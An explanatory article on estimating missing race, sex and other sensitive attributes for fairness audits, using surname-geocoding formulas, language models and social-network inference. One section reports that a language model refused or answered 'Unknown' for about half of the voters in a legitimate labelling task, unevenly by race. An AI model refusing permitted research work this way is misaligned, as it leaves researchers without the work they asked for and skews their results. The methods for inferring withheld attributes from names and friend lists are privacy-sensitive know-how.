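# Inferring missing sensitive attributes for fairness audits, and what it costs in privacy

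## Why do fairness audits need attributes that were never collected?

A fairness audit checks whether a model, or any other set procedure for deciding about people, gives different results to different groups. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic such as race, sex, religion or health. People judge unfair treatment by these characteristics, and the law often restricts their use. Banks, employers, hospitals and regulators run such audits using simple arithmetic. The auditor sorts people by group and compares how often each group got the loan, the interview or the correct diagnosis.

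Sorting people into groups is the hard part of a fairness audit. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or their records are inconsistent. Auditors often estimate the missing attribute from other information, such as surnames, home addresses or social connections. Most research on how well this works concerns race in the United States, and findings that depend on American surnames and segregated neighbourhoods may not apply to religion, disability or other countries.

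### Car loans and mortgages

Suppose a regulator asks a car-loan company whether its approval model disadvantages Black applicants. The company probably does not know which applicants are Black, because US rules generally bar it from asking. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits creditors from asking about an applicant's "race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). The ban is meant to make it harder for loan officers to act on an applicant's race.

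There are exceptions. Some small-business lenders must collect this information about a firm's owners. Any lender may also request this information to test its own compliance, under an exception the Federal Reserve (2003) set out when it revised the regulation. The lender must then tell applicants that they need not answer, that the purpose is to monitor compliance, and that the law forbids discriminating based on their answer or their refusal to answer. It must also disclose any plan to fill in missing answers from an applicant's appearance or surname.

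Mortgage lenders, by contrast, have had to collect this information on home-purchase loans and refinancings since 1977, when the Federal Reserve Board wanted it to help regulators detect discrimination (Thompson, 2013, *Government Monitoring Information Requirements Under the HMDA and the ECOA*). The current rule, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, applies to loans on the borrower's main home and requires the lender to ask for ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. The applicant may refuse, in which case the lender notes ethnicity, race and sex as far as possible "on the basis of visual observation or surname". So even mortgage files, the best source of race data in American lending, mix self-reported attributes with loan officers' guesses.

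### The column the auditor is missing

The two most common fairness measures can be defined with three variables. *A* is the sensitive attribute, with groups *a* and *b*. *Y* is the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), and *Ŷ* is the model's decision (1 if it approves).

Demographic parity is the condition that both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*)

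Equalized odds is the condition that the rates match separately among people who would repay and among people who would not:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0

This compares true-positive rates when *y* = 1 and false-positive rates when *y* = 0. Some auditors ask only for equal true-positive rates, a weaker condition called equal opportunity. The size of a violation, called the disparity, is the difference between the two groups in the rate being compared.

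Here are invented figures for 200 car-loan applicants.

| Group (*A*) | Would repay? (*Y*) | Applicants | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| White | No | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Black | Yes | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Black | No | 40 | 8 | 20% |

The lender approves 76 of 100 white applicants and 62 of 100 Black applicants, so it fails demographic parity by 14 percentage points, but it satisfies equalized odds exactly. When two groups repay at different rates, no model that does better than chance can satisfy both conditions, so the auditor has to decide which one fits the question.

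The car-loan company has every column except the leftmost. Without it, the four rows collapse into two: 126 approvals among 140 people who would repay, and 12 among 60 who would not. Now take a second lender that approves 78 of the 80 creditworthy white applicants and 48 of the 60 creditworthy Black ones, and treats everybody else as before. Its true-positive rates are 97.5% and 80%, and its gap in overall approvals is 26 points. Its two collapsed rows are identical to those of the first lender. No amount of care with the remaining columns will tell the two apart. (A real lender also has holes in the second column, since it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. That problem affects equalized odds and leaves demographic parity alone.)

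### Why leaving race out of the model does not settle the matter

A lender's model can discriminate even if race is not one of its inputs. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy example. A town has a high-income neighbourhood with 70 residents of group *a* and 30 of group *b*, and a low-income neighbourhood with 30 of group *a* and 70 of group *b*. A lender that approves everyone with a high income and nobody with a low one approves 70% of group *a* and 30% of group *b*, without using any information about race.

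Income and address are proxies here, meaning recorded features that correlate with the sensitive attribute. They remain in the data when the attribute is deleted, and a model with many inputs can combine weak proxies into a strong one. Even data that a person would not recognise as demographic can contain the signal. Stanford AIMI's *CheXpert Demo Data* page, which released race labels for a public collection of chest X-rays, gave as its reason that models can "trivially predict" patients' self-reported race from medical images.

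The 40-point gap in the toy example may or may not be unjust. A lender can legitimately consider income, and one could defend the policy on that ground. But no one can debate the gap until someone finds it, and that requires the column the lender left out. A firm that never records race can't report how Black applicants fare, even if it can truthfully report that its model ignores race.

### Never requested, declined, or held elsewhere

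An attribute can be missing in three ways, which call for different remedies.

An organization may never have asked for the attribute. The car lender didn't, so the attribute is blank in every row. Chen and colleagues describe a partial case in health insurance, where plans could ask new members about race and ethnicity but could not get the same information from existing members.

Some people may have declined to state the attribute, so the auditor has it for only part of the population. Those who answered usually differ from the rest, so auditing them alone can hide a disparity. Suppose that half of the white applicants to the first lender in the table state their race, whether or not they are later approved. Among Black applicants, half of those later approved state it (31 of 62), but only 10 of the 38 later refused do. Applicants answer before the decision, but those with a poor credit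 record and earlier refusals may expect trouble and trust the lender less. Among those who answered, the approval rate is 76% for both white applicants and Black applicants (31 of 41), so the 14-point disparity does not appear in the data.

The attribute may also exist, but in a different dataset from the decisions. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) assumes this separation throughout. One dataset links people's features to the attribute, another links the same kinds of features to the outcome, and no dataset has all three. The separation can also occur within a single company, when a compliance department holds the attribute and the engineers who build the model never see it.

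Sensitive attributes can also be missing from medical imaging datasets. In 2018 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a public contest to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using images that 18 radiologists had annotated by hand. Bharti and colleagues use this dataset as their example of one without sensitive attributes, but they are wrong to list age and sex as absent along with race. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper describing the dataset, reports that its compilers added age and sex to the image files, and counts 6,747 male and 5,527 female patients. It mentions no field for race. An auditor could therefore check whether a contest entry misses pneumonia more often in women than in men, but could not make the same comparison between Black and white patients.

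That pattern is typical of the field. *Demographic Reporting in Publicly Available Chest Radiograph Data Sets* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 public chest X-ray datasets and found that 19 reported age, 18 reported sex and 2 reported race or ethnicity.

Even when a dataset includes race, it may do so only for an unrepresentative subset of patients. In MIMIC-CXR, another large public X-ray collection, staff recorded race only for patients who entered intensive care. About 100,000 X-rays of patients who went no further than the emergency department lack it, according to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. These patients didn't decline to give their race, but the effect on an audit is much the same. The usual shortcut is to drop incomplete records, as *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical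 imaging* did with MIMIC and four other datasets. An audit of MIMIC by race that does this risks describing mainly the patients who were ill enough for intensive care.

### What practitioners report

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 industry practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, then surveyed 267 more. Many interviewees could collect demographics only at a coarse level, such as region or school, if at all. Of the survey respondents asked, 70% thought tools for auditing without individual demographics would be at least "very" useful.

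Coarse data was hard to use. One interviewee pointed out that a team might know a school's demographic make-up but not whether only the gifted or the remedial pupils used its product. Another, who worked on automated hiring, described a home-made tool called the "SETHtimator", which guessed a person's sex and ethnicity from their name and internet address. The team judged it too buggy and did not use it.

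For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations. They found that almost every company that gathered its own data had data on gender and age, but few practitioners had data on race outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service. Most therefore did not test for racial bias at all. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said a product manager at a social media firm. Outside consultants and firms that sell software to other businesses had very little sensitive data.

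The reasons Andrus and colleagues heard for not collecting this data were only partly legal. Most participants worked in the US, but European data protection law still shaped what their privacy teams would approve, though few participants thought it ruled out collection entirely. Lawyers worried that a record of disparities could surface in litigation, particularly if the company had no plan to fix them. Others expected that a company already in trouble over data would look worse to the public if it began asking users whether they were Black or white. Some teams had to show that a bias analysis would improve a business metric, and dropped the work when they could not.

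Neither study used a random sample. Both recruited through personal contacts, and Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had already attracted press coverage about bias. The participants wanted to do audits, so the typical product team of the time probably did less. Both studies are also several years old. More recent evidence comes from developers' disclosures about medical AI. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries of all 168 such devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Race or ethnicity appeared in 15.5% of the summaries and sex in 43.5%. An earlier review of devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 found a figure of 3.6% for race or ethnicity.

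Reporting of ethnicity also varies widely between countries. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025), a review of 390 clinical AI studies, found no ethnic breakdown in 84% of the studies worldwide, compared with 44% of the American ones. Both figures measure disclosure, and developers may hold data they don't publish, but unpublished data doesn't help an outside auditor.

### What an auditor can do

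The most direct remedy is to collect the attribute. The self-test exception lets the car lender do this lawfully, but getting answers is difficult. One participant from finance told Andrus and colleagues that response rates to optional surveys were extremely low, and that collecting the data more reliably might increase the firm's liability. The firm used the few answers it had to check data it had inferred by other means. Collection went better in healthcare, where clinicians often need the information for treatment anyway. One participant there compared sharing this information with donating blood.

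Other methods do not need the missing attribute. An auditor can search the data for clusters of people whom the model serves badly, or run the model on a public dataset that includes demographics. One practitioner used no data and instead worked with the client's own experts to draw a causal diagram of the paths by which discrimination could enter. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, sorts the methods for incomplete demographics into six families. These techniques can find real faults. But the clusters are not labeled by race, and a public dataset covers different people, so the regulator cannot use either to learn how this lender's Black applicants fare.

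An organization can always choose not to audit, and this seems to be common. Several people interviewed by Andrus and colleagues said that, without outside pressure or a public commitment to fairness, it was often easier to avoid collecting the data and drawing attention to possible discrimination.

The remaining option is to estimate the sensitive attribute from other data. A method that does this is called an attribute predictor, and its output is an inferred attribute. American financial firms told Andrus and colleagues that they follow the CFPB's lead and estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines an applicant's surname and address. Participants outside finance were divided over inference. One in hiring, where employers already collect race, was "deeply opposed" to guessing it. Another, from a technology company, would not infer race or sexual orientation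 without fully informed consent. Some found inference less objectionable if it produced only an aggregate figure, such as the percentage of women in a dataset.

In at least one situation, a guess may be a better measurement than a person's own answer. A consultant described a platform where the suspected harm came from how users perceived each other's race. An audit there needs the race that other users would assume from a profile, which may differ from what the person would report on a form.

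## How are race and sex estimated from names and addresses?

In the United States, surnames and neighbourhoods both help predict a person's race. In the 2020 census, 91% of people named Garcia described themselves as Hispanic (U.S. Census Bureau, *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States*, 2026). Many neighbourhoods are also home mainly to one group. BISG, the method that American financial firms use, combines surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues designed it for health insurers and tested it on 1.9 million members of a national health plan (*Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, 2009).

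### The calculation behind BISG

Write *r* for a racial group, *s* for a surname and *g* for the area where a person lives. The auditor wants P(*r* | *s*, *g*), the probability that someone belongs to group *r* given their surname and area. The US census publishes race by surname for the whole country, and race by area for everyone who lives there, but no table that crosses the two. Bayes' rule turns the question around:

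P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*s*, *g* | *r*) P(*r*) / P(*s*, *g*)

BISG then assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race. On this assumption, Black people named Smith live in the same places, in the same proportions, as other Black people. P(*s*, *g* | *r*) then splits into P(*s* | *r*) P(*g* | *r*). Since P(*s* | *r*) P(*r*) equals P(*r* | *s*) P(*s*), the formula becomes

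P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) × P(*s*) / P(*s*, *g*)

The fraction at the end has the same value for every racial group. An auditor can therefore leave it out, multiply the remaining terms for each group, and scale the results so that they add up to 1:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) ∝ P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*)

Here P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The figures below are invented.

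| Group | Share of people with the surname | Share of the group's national population in the area | Product | Probability after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 0.01% | 0.000060 | 0.245 |
| Black | 0.35 | 0.05% | 0.000175 | 0.714 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.02% | 0.000010 | 0.041 |

The surname alone suggests that the person is white, but adding the address reverses that guess. The area figures give the share of each group's national population that lives in the area, which is easy to confuse with the area's racial make-up. If the country had 200 million white and 40 million Black residents, this area would have 20,000 of each. Living there would still be strong evidence that someone is Black, because a Black person would be five times as likely as a white person to live there. The surname figures already reflect the larger number of white people nationally, so multiplying them by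 the area's racial make-up would count that imbalance twice.

The independence assumption is only roughly true. For example, the census tables treat Asian Americans as one group, but people named Patel and people named Nguyen tend to live in different places. Greengard and Gelman showed in 2025 that such patterns bias BISG for some minorities, and adjusted for the patterns with voter files that link surnames to places (recounted in Dasanaike, 2026, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*).

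### Where the figures come from

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the US consumer-finance regulator estimated race and ethnicity when examining car lenders and others. The regulator used a list of the 151,671 surnames shared by at least 100 people in the 2000 census, which together covered about 90% of the population. On that list, 73% of Smiths were non-Hispanic white, so the regulator started with a 73% probability that any given Smith was non-Hispanic white. For a compound name such as Smith-Jones, it looked up the first half and tried the second only if the first was not on the list.

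Software then placed each address on the census map. If it found the exact building, the CFPB used the adult population of the surrounding block group, a unit smaller than a census tract. If it found only the street or the ZIP code, the CFPB used the whole ZIP code area.

The CFPB dropped anyone whose surname was not on the list or whose address it could not locate. Elliott and colleagues had kept people with unlisted surnames, assigning each of them the estimated racial mix of everyone missing from the list. The choice matters because, according to Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023) in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, the census lists can miss disproportionately many people from minorities, especially Asian Americans.

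The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names, again limited to names held by at least 100 people. The Bureau had not published first names since the 1990 census.

### A good probability can still give a wrong label

The BISG probabilities are well calibrated if, of 1,000 people who have the invented surname and live in the invented area, about 714 are Black, 245 are white and 41 belong to other groups. In general, a predictor is well calibrated if, among all the people to whom it gives a 70% probability of belonging to a group, about 70% belong to it.

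An auditor who needs one label per person will classify all 1,000 of them as Black and be wrong about 286. The probabilities are correct, but surname and area do not distinguish these people from each other. Adding up the probabilities still gives the right number of people in each group.

In *lBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) compared two ways of estimating racial shares from BISG probabilities on the Florida voter file, which records self-reported race. Assigning each voter to the most likely group overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Assigning labels favours the majority because most people with an ambiguous name and address belong to it, so the minority members among them get the majority's label too.

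A useful predictor must be calibrated and also distinguish between people, with many probabilities near 0 or 1. One that gave every American the national racial mix as their probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but useless to an auditor.

### First names, faulty counts and groups without tables

One addition to BISG is the first name. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which Voicu introduced in 2018, multiplies in one more term, where *f* is the first name:

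P(*r* | *s*, *f*, *g*) ∝ P(*r* | *s*) P(*f* | *r*) P(*g* | *r*)

Adding first names to the estimate also assumes that they are independent of surname and area within each group. Suppose the person in the invented example has a first name shared by 0.2% of white people, 0.05% of Black people and 0.1% of others. The probabilities become 0.552 for white, 0.402 for Black and 0.046 for other, so the best guess changes back to white.

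In practice the average gain is smaller. When Voicu tested both methods on about 279,000 mortgage applications, the average correlation with applicants' reported race rose from 0.82 to 0.84, and the correlation for Black applicants rose from 0.71 to 0.75 (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025, in *STRATA*).

BIFSG needs a good table of first names, and for years the census provided none. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, compiled 4,250 names from mortgage applications. Rosenman and colleagues compiled about 136,000 first names, along with middle names and surnames, from the voter files of six Southern states. Adding these names to BISG cut the share of voters it put in the wrong group from 16.7% to 13.2%, and the share of Asian Americans it missed from 50% to 41%. The tables describe registered voters in states with relatively few Hispanic and Asian residents, so they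 may fit other places less well. Rosenman and colleagues had no census data to check their first names against, but the 2020 census tables now make that check possible.

Another addition to BISG accounts for errors in the census. If the census counted no Asian residents in a block, P(*g* | *r*) is zero, and BISG gives everyone there a zero probability of being Asian, whatever their name. fBISG, a fully Bayesian version that Imai, Olivella and Rosenman introduced in 2022, treats the census counts as uncertain measurements, so a count of zero no longer rules a group out. It can also use first and middle names. On a benchmark of local elected officials that Dasanaike cites, fBISG classified 85.4% of people correctly, compared with 84.5% for BISG.

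Some developers have dropped the formula. Chalavadi and colleagues, of the company aequum AI, trained a neural network on voter and loan records to learn how names and places together predict race. On 981,288 voters held out for testing, it labelled 17.8% of non-white people as white, compared with 28.0% for BISG. An earlier version of their paper gave BISG's figure as 41.8%, but they withdrew that number because it came from a separate experiment on different data. Such mismatches are a common problem in this literature.

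All these methods need a table or a training set that links names to the attribute. The census tables cover only broad racial groups, and few other countries publish anything similar. Chasalow and colleagues therefore developed ℓBISG ("list-powered BISG"), which replaces the table with lists of names. An expert or a language model lists typical names for each group. Software then turns every name into a vector of numbers, placing similar names close together, and scores how likely each name is to belong on each list.

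The scores are not yet probabilities of group membership. The Asian list for Florida includes Lee, for example, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. ℓBISG gets from one to the other by sorting names into clusters and comparing places. Suppose (these figures are also invented) that group A makes up 80% of one town and 20% of another, and that group B makes up the rest. Names from a certain cluster belong to 42% of people in the first town and 18% in the second. If *a* and *b* are the shares of each group with such names, then

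0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.42

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.18

and the solution is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1. These values do the work of the missing table, and Bayes' rule supplies the rest. The calculation needs at least as many places as groups, and the places must differ enough in make-up. It also keeps BISG's assumption that names and places are independent within a group. Chasalow and colleagues tested ℓBISG on Florida and North Carolina voters, the 1900 US census and Lebanon's voter register, and found accuracy and calibration comparable to BISG's. A variant works without local population figures, but it demands better lists.

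### Sex from first names

Auditors usually estimate sex from first names alone. The CFPB used the Social Security Administration's counts of baby names. This works well in the United States because, for most first names, at least 95% of the people with the name are the same sex. Harley, Emerson and Quinn are exceptions, split almost evenly between men and women, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026).

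Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared five tools on 300 authors cited in political science journals, most of them Western. Each tool agreed with a human coder on at least 97% of the authors both classified. The coder worked from public profiles, so the percentage measures agreement with how the authors appear to others.

Sex is much harder to estimate from Chinese names. Writing them in the Latin alphabet removes the characters that distinguish many of them, and men and women often share the same spelling. Pipal and colleagues drew 10,000 of these romanized names, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Even a tool that always chose the more common sex for each name would be right for only 79.7% of the people with those names. Lockhart and colleagues (2023), cited by Pipal and colleagues, surveyed 19,924 scholars and found that the best tool misclassified 43%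 of the Chinese women.

Every tool in that survey also misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. Better name tables cannot fix this, because the tools can only output "male" or "female". A transgender person whose file still has an earlier name may also get the wrong label. An audit that relies on first names can compare men with women, but it cannot show how a model treats nonbinary or transgender people.

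### Language models on the same task

Large language models learn from text that mentions many people by name alongside their ethnicity, religion or nationality, so a model may be able to guess race from a name without any table. Dasanaike's January 2026 study tested this on 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters in each sample. Given a voter's full name and county, the model had to choose one category. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right for 83.8% of the Florida voters and 83.5% of the North Carolina voters, compared with 68.2% and 68.9% for BISG.

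That comparison favored Gemini, because BISG had only the surname and the county. A follow-up from October, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026), gave BISG the first and middle names too. Its accuracy rose to 78.0% and 78.4%, which cut Gemini's lead to between five and six points. Gemini still correctly identified more of the Black voters (81.7% in Florida, against 67.0% for BISG), while BISG correctly identified more of the white voters. Equal group sizes also put BISG at a disadvantage, since its tables describe a country with a white majority.

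The October study also tested 35 models on 2,000 voters from each of four states, using the least reasoning each model allowed. Gemini 3 Flash beat BISG with full names by 3.1 points in South Carolina, 2.4 in Florida and 0.1 in North Carolina, but trailed it by 0.6 in Alabama. Only the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash beat it in all four states. More reasoning did not reliably help. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample as white, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 33%. For the standard US racial categories, a language model therefore offers at best a modest gain over BISG with full names, and an auditor would have to test the particular model first.

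The models beat surname-only BISG even in Alabama and South Carolina, which never post their voter files publicly, and their accuracy held for voters who registered after the models' training data ended. This suggests that the accuracy doesn't come only from memorised voter files, though the models could have memorised some, since North Carolina's is online.

Language models may have another advantage in wealthy areas. In the January study, BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest ZIP codes and more than 65% in the richest. Dasanaike attributes this to BISG's use of local racial make-up, which makes it more likely to classify Black residents of mostly white areas as white. Gemini's errors showed no clear trend with income. In the October study, which covered three states, using a language model nearly halved the link between income and errors for Black voters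 but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters.

Abroad, where auditors often have no name tables, accuracy depends on how strongly names indicate group membership. Dasanaike sampled 500 Lebanese voters from each of the seven largest religious sects, and Gemini correctly identified the sect of 66.5% of them. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. In India, it distinguished between legislators from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two legally protected categories, with 99.2% accuracy. Among village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names often carry no caste marker, it picked the correct one of four caste categories for only 57.7%.

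A label alone also lacks the probability that BISG provides. Gemini, the most accurate model in the main comparison, does not report probabilities. GPT-4o does, but in Florida they differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 16 points, compared with 10 for BISG. Dasanaike reduced this error to 3 points by training a small statistical classifier on labels from a language model.

### Names that a language model leaves unlabelled

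Developers train many language models to be careful with requests about race, and a model may refuse or return "Unknown" instead of a category. Pipal and colleagues measured the effect on 19,998 North Carolina voters, of whom 17,998 reported being white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was right for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the best score of any tool they tested. But it labelled only 50.5% of the voters, and counting the rest as errors lowers its accuracy to 45.1%, the worst score.

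Haiku's high score came largely from labelling the easier names. Pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, was right for 90.0% of the voters whom both tools labelled. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the half of pyethnicity's labels with the highest confidence, its accuracy was 94.1%.

Dropping the unlabelled voters would leave an unrepresentative sample. Haiku gave no label to 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of white voters, but only 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Black people made up 25% of the sample, but an auditor relying on Haiku's labels would put their share at 9.7%. The share left unlabelled also varied with age within each race. Haiku answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters than for younger ones, so the Black voters it labelled were younger than Black voters in general. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black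 voters, but going by Haiku's labels, the difference was more than 10 years. Missing labels caused most of the excess, and wrong labels caused the rest.

The share of names that a language model will label depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. The share that Haiku labelled fell to 31.1% when the prompt included the voter's county, although the extra information should make the task easier. One phrasing led to refusals for 99% of names. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7% of the voters and was right for 78.6% of those. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In Dasanaike's October test, the prompt asked for a domain expert's answer, and any reply outside the four categories counted as an error. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 80.7% in Florida, so it declined to label at most a fifth of the names.

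Missing answers are less harmful if the auditor uses them as evidence. Haiku declined far more often for Black voters than for Hispanic voters, so a refusal is a weak clue to race. Pipal and colleagues used Bayes' rule to update BISG probabilities with each language model's output, including refusals, and label accuracy rose by 3.9 to 5.4 points.

### Surnames taken at marriage

BISG and its relatives work best when people have the surname they were born with. About eight in ten American women in opposite-sex marriages took their husband's. If the husband belongs to another racial group, the surname points to his race instead of hers. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, a study from November, measured the consequences in six Southern states with more than 38 million voters who had reported their race. This is how often BIFSG chose the right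 group:

| Self-reported group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |

Among Hispanic voters, the gap between men and women is 2.5 points at ages 18 to 25 and 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50, which hints that marriage matters.

A more direct test uses maiden names, taken from two decades of North Carolina voter files. Dasanaike selected women who had changed their surname and now shared it with a man of another race at the same address, then ran BIFSG on each woman with both her current and her earlier surname. Using the earlier surname raised BIFSG's accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6% for the Hispanic women and from 13.5% to 40.1% for the Asian women. For women whose partner was of their own race, earlier surnames gave slightly worse results than current ones, so the improvement must come from removing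 the husband's name.

In the data, 13.1% of Asian women and 5.8% of Hispanic women have the surname of a partner of another race. Excluding these women narrows the accuracy gap between men and women from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points among Asian voters and from 6.8 to 4.0 among Hispanic voters. Husbands' surnames account for up to about half of the Asian gap and two-fifths of the Hispanic gap, and Dasanaike does not explain the rest. Dasanaike had to infer which voters were couples from shared addresses and similar ages, and could not identify same-sex couples.

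For these women, both the probabilities and the labels are wrong. An Asian woman who takes a typically white surname gets the same low surname probability of being Asian as everyone else with that surname. BIFSG may be well calibrated across everyone with the surname and still greatly underestimate her probability of being Asian. Adding up the probabilities will then undercount women like her, which distorts any comparison in which they differ from other Asian women. Language models have the same weakness because they use the same names.

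In Lebanon, women keep their own surname when they marry, but the state moves their voter registration to the husband's home locality. Using names and localities together, ℓBISG identified the sect of 88.6% of women registered on their own sect's list, but only 29.4% of those on another sect's list, where women who marry across sects are usually registered. Using the surname alone raised the second figure to 52.0% but lowered the first to 68.8%. Because far more women are on their own sect's list, dropping the locality for all women would do more harm than good. It cannot be dropped for married women alone, because the register does not record who is married.

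## How can social connections reveal an attribute a person withheld?

Names and addresses reveal little about a person's sexual orientation or political views. A list of the person's friends may reveal more, because people tend to befriend others like themselves (homophily). If some users of a social network state an attribute on their profiles, anyone who can see who is friends with whom can guess it for those who left it blank. Hiding one's friend list may not help, because each friendship usually appears on the friend's list too.

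### Counting friends

The simplest predictor uses the share of a user's disclosing friends who belong to each group as the probability that the user belongs to it. Suppose Nina has not stated whether she belongs to group A or group B. Six of her friends have stated theirs, and five of the six are in A. Nina's predicted probability of being in A is therefore 5/6, or 83%.

That figure ignores how strong homophily is. Suppose the two groups are equally large, so that the odds are even before anyone looks at Nina's friends, and suppose each friend independently belongs to the same group as Nina with probability 0.8. The odds that she is in A are then

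(0.8⁵ × 0.2) / (0.2⁵ × 0.8) = (0.8 / 0.2)⁴ = 256 to 1

With a matching probability of 0.6, the same friends give odds of only about 5 to 1, or 84%. At 0.5, they provide no information, although the simple count still gives 83%.

A person's friends are rarely independent evidence. If Nina met all five of her friends in A by joining one choir, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. In the extreme case, they count as a single friend, who cancels out the friend in B, and the odds drop from 256 to 1 back to even. The right odds are usually in between. A predictor that treats every friend as independent evidence will give overconfident, badly calibrated probabilities even when its best guess is right.

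### What the early studies found

The foundational measurements date from 2009 and 2010 and reflect the social networks of that time, when Facebook by default showed each user's friends to everyone in the same university or city network.

Zheleva and Getoor (2009), in *To Join or Not to Join*, hid half of the profiles in several datasets at random and tried to recover the missing attribute. Two of the datasets came from the photo-sharing site Flickr (9,179 users from 55 countries) and from Facebook (1,598 first-year students at a small college). This is how often each method was right:

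| Method | Country (Flickr) | Sex (Facebook) | Political views (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common answer | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Count the friends in each group | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Train a classifier on the whole friend list | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Train a classifier on group memberships | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |

Predicting a person's withheld attribute by counting the friends in each group was barely more accurate than ignoring friends altogether. Only 23.5% of the Flickr links joined people from the same country, and 49.9% of the students' friendships were between people of the same sex, about what would be expected by chance.

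The whole friend list worked much better for country and sex. The classifier gets one yes-or-no input for every other user, indicating whether that user is a friend. It can learn that most of a student's friends whose sex is known are women, and infer that another friend of the same student is probably a woman too. Stanford News (2018) reported later research that helps explain why this can work without homophily. Some men strongly prefer male friends and others strongly prefer female friends, so the average shows no preference. Two people who share a friend may then resemble each other even though neither resembles the friend. The researchers call this pattern monophily.

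Group memberships were even more revealing. When Zheleva and Getoor used only the Flickr groups dominated by users from one country, they could make a prediction for about half of the hidden users, and 83.6% of those predictions were right. One user claimed to be from all over the world but belonged to a group named after a Mexican magazine. The Facebook data had no groups, so Zheleva and Getoor used favourite books, music and films instead. None of the methods helped much in predicting political views.

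Friendships best reveal the attributes that determine whom people meet. In *You Are Who You Know*, Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010) studied 1,220 Rice University undergraduates on Facebook. Their algorithm starts with a few known members of a group and repeatedly adds the student who most increases the density of links within the group relative to chance. Given 20% of a residential college's members, it found more than 80% of the rest, and over 95% of the students it picked belonged to the college. Rice assigns undergraduates to these colleges at random, so the links come from living and eating together. The algorithm failed for students' majors, which do not form tight clusters.

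Mislove and colleagues also examined about 63,000 Facebook users in New Orleans. Friends were 53 times as likely to share a high school as expected by chance, but only 1.9 times as likely to share political views. Of 7,203 groups of users with the same profile entry, only 92 formed clear clusters. One of the paper's examples of an entry whose users nobody would expect to cluster was "sex: female".

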